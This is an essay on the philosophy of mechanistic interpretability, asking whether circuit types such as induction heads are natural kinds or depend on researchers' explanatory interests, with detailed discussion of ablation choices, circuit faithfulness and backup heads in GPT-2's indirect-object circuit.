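# Whether kinds of mechanism in neural networks are fixed by the world or by explanatory interests

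## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to work out, component by component, which computations a trained neural network performs. Training produces millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand, and researchers try to find the algorithms in them. Neel Nanda, who works in the field, compared this on the podcast AXRP to turning a compiled program back into source code. When researchers find the same arrangement in several networks, they give it a name, such as "curve detector" or "induction head". They use these names roughly as biologists use "ribosome", for a type of thing that anyone who took a network apart would find.

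Philosophers who study mechanisms in biology and neuroscience have reasons to be cautious about that last step. Many of them hold that where a mechanism ends, and which mechanisms count as the same, depends partly on what the investigator wants to explain. If they are right about cells and brains, they may also be right about neural networks. "Induction head" would then be a grouping that suits certain purposes, and an investigator with a different purpose would group the parts differently. Judging this requires some terms from both philosophy and neural network research.

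### Gold, dirt and fuzzy kinds

A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold can expect every other pure sample to have the same melting point, and likewise for density, conductivity and reactions with acids. But a chemist who fully analyses the dirt in one garden learns almost nothing about the dirt beside a motorway, because samples of dirt have little in common except that people don't want dirt on their shoes. Philosophers call a category like gold projectible, meaning that we can infer things about new members from known ones. A natural kind is a grouping that supports induction and explanation because of how the world is, and not only because of how we choose to sort things.

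Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traces the link between induction and kinds to a difficulty in Locke. Suppose every sample of a substance examined so far has had a certain power because of its microscopic structure. This gives us reason to expect the same power in the next sample only if we also have reason to think its structure is similar. A category with arbitrary boundaries gives us no such reason, so a category that works for induction must depend at least in part on the causal structure of its members.

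Philosophers disagree about what else a natural kind requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) collects the usual proposals, including that kinds should form a hierarchy and that no smooth series of intermediate cases should connect one kind to the next. Chemical elements pass the second test easily, since chlorine has 17 protons, argon has 18, and no nucleus has a number in between. Species do badly on it, and so would most categories that interpretability researchers name, because those researchers usually score components on a scale and some components score in the middle.

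The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that fuzzy categories of this sort should not count as natural kinds. They rest on family resemblance, he wrote in a passage that Boyd quotes, and "what puts things into a family is not nature but people in concert." Boyd replied that a shared causal mechanism can hold a cluster of properties together. On his homeostatic property cluster account, a kind is such a cluster. Its properties often occur together, but no member need have all of them. Animals of one species, for example, have similar but not identical anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and in sexually reproducing species interbreeding maintains the similarity. Biologists have to find out which properties and mechanisms count, and how much.

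Kinds still have fuzzy edges on this account, and Boyd argues that they should. New species arise through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, so a definition that allowed no intermediate cases would hide a central fact about evolution. Borderline cases alone are therefore poor evidence that people drew the boundary. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026), a recent defence of the account, argues that a disease's pathophysiology is the mechanism that makes its symptoms, response to treatment and prognosis tend to occur together.

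Boyd did not think every category works this way. He suggests that the definition of "gene" should contain few conventional elements, that the definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary, and that "legally married in New York State" is a mixed case. The more people use a category for induction and explanation, the more closely its definition has to fit the world. Induction heads could also be a mixed case.

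Neural networks are artefacts, but they may still contain kinds that are not just human categories. Vitamin C made in a factory is still vitamin C, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts rutherfordium, a synthetic element, as a good candidate for a natural kind, though it is less sure about some artificial compounds. Boyd accepts that human practices often affect the things people classify through ordinary causal routes, but he denies that adopting a classification can add to the causal powers of those things in any other way. Engineers cause a network to have whatever parts it has by choosing its architecture and training text, but this does not settle whether those parts fall into kinds.

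### Mechanisms and what they explain

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the standard modern definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In its example of signalling between nerve cells, one neuron releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors, and the second cell depolarises. The molecules and receptors are the entities; releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities; and their order and spacing make up the organisation. Later definitions relaxed the regularity requirement to include mechanisms that work only once. This report uses the core they kept, that a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon.

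Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, which is the behaviour or capacity that someone cites the mechanism to explain. Much of the dispute stems from a claim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) that the phenomenon also determines what is inside the mechanism, because something counts as a component by being relevant to the phenomenon.

This report uses "mechanism" in two senses. In Boyd's account, it means whatever causes a kind's properties to occur together, as interbreeding does for a species. In interpretability, it usually means a part of a network that performs a computation, and these parts are what researchers want to classify. The two may coincide if a circuit's own wiring explains why its properties occur together, but they need not.

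### How an induction head works

Most current language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that each read from a shared store and add their output to it. The store holds one vector for each position in the text. Some layers, called MLP layers, process each position separately. The others consist of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier positions to later ones.

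Each head performs two separable calculations. The first determines which positions it reads from. The head multiplies the vector $x$ at each position by matrices learned in training to produce a query, $W_Q x$, and a key, $W_K x$. The larger the dot product between the query at the present position and the key at an earlier one, the more heavily the head weights that earlier position. The second calculation determines what information the head copies. It produces a value, $W_V x$, where $W_V$ is also learned, and another matrix converts this value into the head's output. A head can therefore select a position because of one property and copy different information from it.

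In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a unit of representation, which they take to be a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers its neurons output for a given input). In work on transformers, the nodes of a circuit are often whole attention heads instead of features. In a sense that covers both uses, a circuit is a subgraph of a network's components said to carry out a particular computation. Circuits are the closest thing in a network to what philosophers call a mechanism.

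In the string A B C D A, where the letters can stand for any tokens, B is a reasonable guess for the next token because it followed A the first time. Two attention heads in different layers together produce that guess.

1. The previous-token head sits in the earlier layer. At every position it reads from the position just before and writes down which token it found there. Position 2 already held the information "B"; now it also holds "preceded by A". Position 3 holds "C, preceded by B", and so on along the string.
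2. The matching head sits in a later layer. At position 5, where the token is A, it forms a query from that token. Its keys come from the "preceded by" information that the previous-token head left behind, so the query for A matches the key at position 2.
3. From position 2 the matching head carries away the token itself, which is B, and adds to the network's score for B as the next token.

Strictly, "induction head" refers only to the matching head, the attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In a standard transformer it requires the previous-token head, so single-layer models, where no head can use another's output, do not develop induction heads. The procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row, its induction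 heads still attended to the right places, although the input looked nothing like the training text.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned that behaviour into a definition in a successor paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). They concede that they first used the term more loosely, for the heads in "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together". That earlier usage resembles Boyd's account of kinds as clusters of properties. They chose a behavioural test partly because analysing the weights directly is much harder in large models, and then set out to show that the heads which pass it fit the mechanism found in small ones.

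The criterion for induction heads has since changed again. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses prefix matching alone, on the ground that nearly all heads can copy to some degree, so copying doesn't clearly distinguish induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) add a new type, the concept-level induction head, which copies whole lexical units rather than single tokens. These changes are consistent with both realism and scepticism about kinds. A realist can say that definitions of real kinds should change as people learn more, as Boyd would expect, while a sceptic can say that researchers are adjusting a label to suit their current task.

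The main experimental tool is ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output to see what changes. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times while studying in-context learning in 34 transformers. In-context learning is a model's improvement at prediction as a text goes on, and they measured it by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all of that improvement appeared to come from induction heads. They did not ablate their full-scale models, and their evidence there was mainly correlational. Feucht and colleagues looked for a different effect, and found that when they ablated token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

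An ablation can show, then, that a component matters for something. The experimenter has already decided what to measure.

### Three ways to depend on interests

"Our interests decide which kinds of circuit there are" can mean several things, and only one of them conflicts with the view that such kinds are natural.

Explanatory interests might only select which kinds get studied. A laboratory worried about models that reproduce copyrighted text will study copying before arithmetic, so its catalogue of circuits will look lopsided, but every entry could still be a real kind. John Dupré's "promiscuous realism", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, goes further and allows many classifications of the same things to cut across one another. For example, gardeners count calla lilies as lilies, but botanists exclude them from the genus *Lilium*. Dupré accepts both groupings as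 legitimate and insists that this is realism, because the shared properties exist whichever grouping a person needs.

The evidence might also leave a boundary open. Locke seems to have thought that substances could have real essences that the science of his day was ill equipped to find, so the categories in use were conventional because nothing better was available. Interpretability has many open questions of this kind. Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads and in-context learning might appear together in training because of a third factor. Perhaps a model first learns to combine its layers at that point, which makes several mechanisms possible at once. Better experiments could show whether this is so, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

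The dispute is over the remaining possibility, that interests help to settle where a kind's boundaries lie. In this report, a classification is interest-relative if it is settled only once a purpose of inquiry is given. Before then, there would be no fact about whether a particular head belongs with the others. The thesis that kinds are interest-relative is milder than strong conventionalism, which holds that nature contains no divisions at all. Defenders of the milder thesis can accept every causal claim in the interpretability literature, and can agree with Boyd that naming things does not change their powers. But they deny that the causal facts together single out one way of grouping.

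A thought experiment can separate ignorance from interest-relativity. Two researchers know everything about a network, including every weight, its activations on every input, the result of every possible ablation, and the whole course of its training, but they disagree over whether a pair of heads belongs to one kind. If one of them must be mistaken, the kind has boundaries of its own. If neither is mistaken until somebody says what the grouping is for, the boundaries depend partly on interests. Researchers can get closer to this position with networks than with cells, because anyone who has the weights can read them all and repeat an experiment on an exact copy. The reply that more data will settle the disagreement is therefore weaker here than in biology.

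The distinction between selecting and constituting is harder to maintain. If a network contained a real grouping for every possible purpose, calling them all real would be trivial, and choosing one would amount to drawing the boundary. A realist therefore needs the groupings to be fairly few, or needs some to be better than others by a standard, such as projectibility, that does not depend on those purposes.

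### The two readings

Realists hold that training produces these types and researchers discover them. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in four different vision architectures. They wrote that if such universality held broadly, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", though they called their evidence anecdotal. The evidence for induction heads is stronger. Olsson and colleagues followed transformers through training and found that the heads formed abruptly in every model with more than one layer, in a narrow window after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Nanda said in his AXRP interview that his team had found them in every transformer it had looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters. A category that training keeps producing without any engineer designing it in, and that supports predictions about networks nobody has examined yet, looks much more like gold than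 like dirt. It encourages the hope of dividing networks into kinds that exist independently of our interests.

On the interest-relative reading, a mechanism's boundary depends on the phenomenon it is used to explain, and people choose which phenomena to explain. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" when investigators decide which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of one type, and where one mechanism stops and another begins. Since Boyd bases kinds on mechanisms, any convention in how mechanisms are identified also affects the kinds. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, add that nobody had fully spelled out what a homeostatic mechanism is; Craver filled the gap with the notion used in mechanistic explanation, which made the account interest-relative.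 If the interest-relative reading is right, the wide occurrence of induction heads is weaker evidence than it seems that the world fixes the kind. Researchers who apply one test, chosen for one purpose, to many networks will find things that pass it in many networks, and a different test might have sorted the same heads differently. Olah and colleagues presented their claims about features and circuits both as empirical claims and as normative ones about how it is useful to understand a network.

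The better reading may vary from one choice to the next, so we have to ask of each choice whether the network or the inquirer determines it. The order in which we take the choices matters. For example, nobody can say which components belong to a mechanism before saying what it is a mechanism of.

1. Which phenomenon is the mechanism supposed to explain: the copying of a repeated string, or in-context learning at large?
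2. Where does its boundary run? The previous-token head could be part of the mechanism or only a condition for it.
3. At what grain, that is, at what level of detail, should one describe two circuits when asking whether they are of the same type?
4. Which cause defines the kind, the way the circuit works now or the training that produced it?
5. Into what parts should anyone divide the network in the first place, and does the network permit only one such decomposition?
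6. Which account of natural kinds should the result satisfy? Boyd's has rivals. For Muhammad Ali Khalidi a kind is a highly connected node in a causal network, whose core properties cause many others, while Matthew Slater asks only that the properties in a cluster reliably indicate one another, whatever holds them together.

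## Choosing the phenomenon and drawing the mechanism's boundary

Craver's argument that people help to draw the boundaries of mechanisms begins from premises that most philosophers of mechanism accept. It has four steps.

1. A mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head, and a mechanism explains that behaviour, but there is no such thing as the mechanism of the worm.
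2. Things count as parts of a mechanism only relative to a way of taking the whole apart, and the phenomenon guides how to take it apart. The neurons that respond to the touch are parts of the mechanism for backing away. The worm's eggs are not, although they are just as much inside the worm.
3. A system does many things, and nothing in the system marks out one of them as the thing to explain.
4. So until someone chooses what to explain, the system has no single division into working parts.

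Onishi and Serpico quote Craver's conclusion that, unless nature comes with aims built in, "there is no principle for dividing the organism into working parts".

Steps 1 and 2 make boundaries depend on phenomena, which would be harmless if the world determined what the phenomena are. Step 3 denies that it does, so a realist might start there. Training a language model favours one behaviour, predicting the next token of the training text, whatever researchers later take an interest in, so perhaps that is the phenomenon. But almost every component of a trained model presumably contributes something to predicting text in general, so the mechanism for it is more or less the whole network. Somebody has to pick a narrower behaviour to draw a boundary around anything smaller.

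### A test for what belongs

After choosing a behaviour to explain, researchers still need a way to tell the parts of its mechanism from things that are merely nearby. Under Craver's proposal, mutual manipulability, a component must be part of the system, some change to the component must change the system's behaviour, and some change to the behaviour must change the component. Neuroscientists test the second condition by damaging a brain area and watching what the animal does, and the third by giving the animal a task and recording from the area.

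Baumgartner and Casini (2025) call this a widely received account, but they are among the critics who have argued that its last condition makes no sense. A whole includes its parts. Nobody can intervene on the whole while leaving the part alone, and then see whether the part changes as a result. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply by redescribing the experiments. They treat the phenomenon as a process with an input (the touch on the worm's head) and an output (the backward movement). A component belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two, and three results together are enough to establish this:

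- When experimenters supply the input but block the component, the output changes or fails to occur.
- When they stimulate the component directly, the output occurs.
- When they supply the input and the output follows, they find the component active.

The component's activity also has to match across the experiments. If researchers stimulate a neuron so strongly that it dies, they don't learn what it does when a hair brushes the worm.

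Craver and colleagues do not claim that every component will pass the test. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle between the pedals, and the bicycle won't go without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket. Redundant parts also fail the test. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other compensates and the blood's concentration hardly changes, although both kidneys were regulating it.

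The test also takes the phenomenon for granted, because the experimenter decides what the input and output are. In a language model, the input is a set of prompts, and the output is usually a number that researchers calculate from the model's predictions. If they change the prompts or calculate a different number, they are testing for the parts of a different mechanism.

### The realist reply

A realist can accept all of this. In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser sets out the reply that scientists choose which phenomenon to study, but once they have specified it sufficiently, the boundary of its mechanism no longer depends on them. Similarly, who is tallest in the room depends on which room we mean, but once we have picked a room, we don't get to choose the answer. On this view, interests only select which mechanisms people look at.

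Kaiser contrasts this with the antirealism of William Bechtel, who holds that scientists impose boundaries on entities and activities that have none. She objects that if it is indeterminate which things belong to which mechanism, then the world contains no mechanisms, only loose entities and activities. That seems right, though Bechtel could accept it and treat "mechanism" as a term for how scientists explain things. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that philosophers have not yet spelled out the standards they offer for causes, parts and levels. If so, the realist cannot yet say how the phenomenon fixes the boundary.

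Kaiser's word "sufficiently" also covers a lot of detail. To study spatial memory in rats, neuroscientists need a protocol that specifies which cues the animal sees, how many training trials it gets, what they will measure, and what result counts as remembering. A second laboratory may change the cues or the number of trials and still report on "spatial memory". The two laboratories may be studying different phenomena, with different mechanisms, under the same name. The realist has to say that each protocol fixes a mechanism, while "spatial memory" may not fix one. This saves the reply, but there could then be as many mechanisms as protocols, and the realist wanted real groupings to be fairly few.

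### Induction heads in another circuit

The protocol for induction heads uses a repeated string of random tokens. Ordinary text contains much else, and researchers disagree about how specialised these heads are. Some who have studied them on random samples of text think most of them mainly do induction, but there is a well-studied case in which they do something else.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads that was small even in 2022, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if a sentence opens with the information that Mary and John went to the store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They found a circuit of 26 heads, in seven classes, that identifies the indirect object in three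 main steps.

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared and record where.
2. Another group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this record to turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two induction heads help with step 1. At the second "John" they attend to the token that followed the first "John", as they would in a repeated string. But that token is "went", which is no use as an answer. Later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues also ran the two induction heads on repeated random tokens, and the heads passed both of Olsson and colleagues' tests, prefix matching and copying.

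The same heads are therefore parts of at least two mechanisms, and the name "induction head" reflects the one that researchers described first. This isn't much of a problem for a realist. Kaiser points out that ATPases, a kind of protein, occur in many different mechanisms and keep their properties in all of them. The two heads likewise seem to perform the same matching operation in both settings, while later layers use the result differently. A kind defined by this operation may be more robust than one defined by what the operation is useful for.

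### Where the circuit's boundary came from

Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by its logit difference, the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John", which averaged 3.56. When they switched off every head outside the circuit, the average was still 87% of this figure. Researchers call this percentage the circuit's faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues switched off heads using mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Setting the output to zero (zero ablation) is an arbitrary choice, since later components may rely on the head's average output. Their reference prompts contained three unrelated names, so the average keeps the information that a name is due but removes the information about which name. They also left all the MLP layers running, because they had decided to focus on attention heads. When they removed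 every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Those layers are causally necessary, but they are outside the circuit because of how the researchers framed the study.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such decisions matter. They counted six choices in the design of an ablation, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to put in place of the original value, and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. On the indirect-object circuit the results varied widely:

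- When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the typical score rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit preferred "Mary" to "John" more strongly than the full model did.
- When they replaced activations with values from another prompt (resample ablation) instead of an average, the score fell.
- When they ablated at every token position, and not only at those the circuit specified, the score also fell.
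- When they averaged the percentages for individual prompts, instead of taking a percentage of the averages, the score rose substantially.

Even with one fixed method, scores varied greatly from prompt to prompt, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a related problem on another task, where testing whole components instead of connections made even incomplete circuits look faithful.

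These results concern a circuit's score, which could be unreliable even if the circuit had a definite boundary. Miller and colleagues therefore turned to a case where they knew the right answer, a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a short program instead of training it. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The model uses one of its connections only to tell which position it is at. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

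In an earlier study, three automatic search methods recovered this model's circuit imperfectly. The study's reference circuit assumed zero ablation, while the methods used or approximated resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

This comes close to the thought experiment about two researchers who know everything. We know the complete program, but whether the connection is part of the circuit still depends on whether we count working out the position as part of the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone also specifies the ablation method and the measure. Similarly, for the indirect-object circuit, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only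 wants to explain which name it outputs.

But the result also supports the realist's conditional claim. Once the researchers had settled what the task was, three different algorithms agreed exactly. The choice of ablation had implicitly specified part of the phenomenon, namely whether to explain why "Mary" rather than "John" or why "Mary" rather than any other word. A realist therefore has to include this contrast in "the phenomenon", along with the prompts and the measure. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, likewise want researchers to specify what they are explaining before they assume that a neuron, a head or a circuit is the right thing to explain it with.

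### Self-repair, order and thresholds

Wang and colleagues ran into a further difficulty when they removed all three name-mover heads at once. These heads write the answer, yet removing them reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effect after the removal and called them backup name movers.

Later work found similar self-repair elsewhere. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer makes another increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. For many heads in the later layers, other components partly made up for the head's effect after it was ablated. So ablating an important head can make it look unimportant. As Hu and colleagues put it, the change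 after an intervention reflects both the component and how the rest of the system responds.

To see how this affects a circuit's boundary, suppose a model scores 100 on some task and four heads account for the whole score.

- The detector head contributes 40 and the helper head contributes 10, whatever the others do.
- The main head contributes 50.
- The backup head contributes nothing while the main head is present. If the main head is missing, the backup contributes 40.

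If researchers remove one head at a time from the intact model, the score falls by 40 for the detector, 10 for the helper, 10 for the main head and 0 for the backup. Suppose they instead look for the circuit by pruning, as some automatic methods do. They remove a head and leave it out if the score drops by less than some threshold. Otherwise, they put it back before going on to the next head.

| Threshold | Order of removal | Heads left in the circuit | Circuit's score |
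|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | main, backup, detector, helper | main, detector, helper | 100 |
| 5 | backup, main, detector, helper | main, detector, helper | 100 |
| 20 | main, backup, detector, helper | backup, detector | 80 |
| 20 | backup, main, detector, helper | main, detector | 90 |

In the third row, removing the main head lowers the score by only 10 because the backup takes over, so the researchers leave the main head out. The score then depends on the backup, and removing it would lower the score by 40, so they keep it. The resulting circuit contains the backup but omits the head that normally performs the task.

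The effect of removal order is an artefact that better experiments can eliminate. There are only sixteen combinations of four heads, and someone who knew the score for each wouldn't need to prune. They would still need a rule for drawing a boundary from those scores, and two sensible rules give different results for the backup. Including a head if it contributes in the undamaged model leaves the backup out, while including a head if it would matter after some other heads were removed brings the backup in.

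Wang and colleagues preferred a standard of the second sort. Let $F$ be the average score, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit. They call a circuit complete if, for every set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, so that the circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same heads. The circuit with a perfect score in the example fails this. Without the main head it scores 50, but the model without the main head scores 90. The actual 26-head circuit also failed when the researchers searched hard for damaging sets, with a difference of up to 3.09 against an original score of 3.56. Faithfulness alone would not have decided the matter, since a smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful.

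The invented backup is easier to classify by causal betweenness than by the removal test. Both kidneys are working before surgery, so both lie on the causal path, but the invented backup is idle in the undamaged model and so does not. Real backup heads are harder to classify, because four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while others attended to both names or mainly to "John".

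A realist can say that the two rules answer different questions: how the undamaged model arrives at "Mary", and what keeps it arriving at "Mary" under damage. The status of the backup follows from which question we choose. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses the second by ranking heads according to how much their ablation effect grows after the main heads are removed. On the indirect-object circuit, this ranked a known backup head above another candidate about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the selected heads to the incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. These results are good evidence that backup heads are there in the network to be discovered, and that experimenters will mostly miss them if they study only the undamaged model.

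The threshold is harder to deal with, because a fuller description of the task would not determine it. In the example, the helper is included at a threshold of 5 and excluded at 20. The realist could include every component with any effect at all, but in a densely connected network that would probably be nearly all of them. A better option is to look for gaps between components' scores. When Wang and colleagues tested whether heads copy names, the three name movers put the right name among their top five predictions in more than 95% of samples, against less than 20% for an average head. Many different thresholds would pick out the same three heads. Other members of the circuit had much smaller effects, some not far above 1% of the model's score, and the line could easily have been drawn elsewhere among them.

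*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) systematically varied the analyst's choice of ablation, measure, size threshold and prompts for one model and one task. The paper's instability score was 0.27 for the resulting circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The network therefore constrains the result, but the analyst's choices still change it a lot.

Some of this variation is due to ignorance. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that researchers estimate the importance of each connection from a limited set of examples and then apply a cut-off, which can turn small fluctuations in the estimates into different circuits. More examples should reduce the fluctuations, but they don't determine where the cut-off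 should be.

*CIRCUS* (2026) tries to make the cut-off matter less. It runs the search under many configurations, counts how often each connection survives, and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. The counts depend on which configurations the analyst includes, as the paper acknowledges, so a realist who identifies the mechanism with the core seems to me to be moving too quickly. Still, a connection that survives under a wide range of reasonable choices depends on those choices much less than one that survives under only some of them.

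### Boundaries without a phenomenon

The discussion so far assumes that someone first picks a behaviour. Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability suggests a way to avoid this. A system is nearly decomposable if its components interact more strongly within groups than across them. Researchers could find the groups in such a system from the pattern of interactions, without asking what the groups are for, so Craver's conclusion would be false of it.

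Simon also gave a reason to expect this structure. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, retell his story of two watchmakers who are constantly interrupted. Tempus has to hold every piece in place until the watch is finished, so he loses all his work at each interruption. Hora builds stable components first, so he loses only the one he is working on, and he prospers. Evolved systems should therefore tend to consist of fairly independent components. This reasoning does not obviously carry over to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together, repeatedly, and has no partial assembly that an interruption could destroy. Networks may be modular for other reasons, but Simon's story is weak evidence that they are.

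Kaiser raises two objections to using interaction strength as a boundary. Somebody again has to set a threshold for how strong is strong enough, and the criterion doesn't exclude background conditions. In transformers, strength is also hard to measure. Every attention head can read what all earlier layers have written to the shared store, so it could be connected to almost any component in those layers. If researchers measure the strength of a connection by its weights, they will count connections that are hardly ever active on ordinary text. If they measure it by activity, they have to choose which text to run through the model. The training text is the least arbitrary choice, and a realist could reasonably insist on it.

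A group that passed the test would still not be a mechanism for anything in particular. Membranes enclose muscle fibres, but the mechanism of muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters from outside the membrane. Similarly, if GPT-2 small's two induction heads belonged to a compact module for continuing repeated strings, the indirect-object mechanism would include those heads and so cross the module's boundary.

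The units that engineers build in don't remove the difficulty either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't correspond neatly to meaningful roles. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, therefore count as a component any structure that serves a function in the system, including a circuit or a representation spread over many neurons. This is sensible, but identifying parts by their functions again requires choosing a phenomenon.

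Near-decomposability could still give the realist more limited support. It might supply parts that many mechanisms share, as many mechanisms share ATPases. People would continue to choose which behaviour to explain, and therefore which of these parts to include, but the parts themselves would not depend on that choice.

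## Deciding when two circuits are the same type of mechanism

Researchers who have settled on a behaviour and found the circuit for it in each of two networks may still disagree over whether the two circuits are of one type. Boyd's account seems to offer a rule, since it ties each kind to the mechanism that holds its properties together. In Onishi and Serpico's examples from psychiatry, schizophrenia should be split into two disorders if it turns out to have two kinds of mechanism behind it, and major and minor depression should be lumped together if they turn out to share a single kind. The new categories should then be better for prediction and treatment, because they follow the causes more closely.

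Scientists often cite dissociations, in which one ability survives the loss of another, as a reason to split one kind into several. Some people with brain damage can no longer form memories of facts and events but can still learn new skills. Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* examines whether this dissociation shows that memory is not a single kind.

### Why the rule needs a grain

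The rule works only if there is a fact about whether two mechanisms are of the same kind. Craver argues that this depends on how much detail we include, which Onishi and Serpico call the degree of abstraction problem. All induction heads are alike if we say only that they find an earlier copy of the current token and copy what came next, but no two are alike if we list their weights. A description between these two might include how many previous-token heads each one relies on, which would group some induction heads together and separate others.

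Counting only the differences that have causal effects would still put almost every circuit in a type of its own. Any difference that someone can detect between two circuits has some effect, if only on the measuring instrument. Even changing one weight in its sixth decimal place will usually shift the network's output scores very slightly.

A realist could restrict the rule to differences that affect the phenomenon. This helps, but it moves the problem to the description of the phenomenon. "Adds two numbers correctly" and "adds two numbers correctly, and with equal confidence in every case" are different phenomena, and a difference between circuits can matter to one and not to the other. (Causal abstraction and Jantzen's dynamical kinds are more technical attempts to fix the grain, and they belong with the discussion of causal networks below.)

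*Mechanisms, Types, and Abstractions* (2022) proposes that a mechanism is an abstraction, a directed graph that relates types of entity to types of activity. Two networks would then have the same mechanism if they instantiate the same graph. This clarifies what we are comparing, but somebody still has to choose the types. A network that multiplies two inputs and one that averages them perform the same type of activity if the type is "combine the two inputs", but not if "multiply the two inputs" and "average the two inputs" are separate types.

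### A stalemate over concepts

*Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds* (Taylor 2018) describes a dispute that remains unresolved even though both sides use Boyd's criteria. Psychologists distinguish three sorts of concept. A prototype of a dog records the typical features of dogs, exemplars are memories of particular dogs, and a theory contains beliefs about why dogs are as they are. The philosophers Edouard Machery and Dan Weiskopf agree that each of these is a natural kind. Weiskopf thinks concepts as a whole are a natural kind too, but Machery disagrees and thinks psychologists should stop using the term "concept".

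Weiskopf and Machery mostly agree on the facts about concepts but disagree about how detailed a similarity has to be. Weiskopf points out that all concepts can combine with others, as "wooden" and "spoon" do. Machery accepts this but replies that prototypes, exemplars and theories do different jobs when they combine. Machery also accepts Weiskopf's point that long-term memory stores all concepts, but thinks the rules for storing and retrieving them probably differ. When Weiskopf argues that people acquire prototypes and exemplars by the same mechanism, Machery answers that the processes are unlikely to be similar "except at a very coarse grain".

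Taylor objects that the compromise of treating concepts as one kind with three sub-kinds begs the question against Machery, who denies that the coarse similarities between the three are enough to make a kind. Boyd's account can't settle the matter either, because it requires members of a kind to share many properties and a common mechanism without specifying how many properties, or at what grain to describe the properties and the mechanism. Taylor calls the account a bad cookie cutter for dividing things into kinds, though possibly still a good explanation of what kinds are. He gives the same answer to Craver, who had complained that the account gives little help in choosing between taxonomies.

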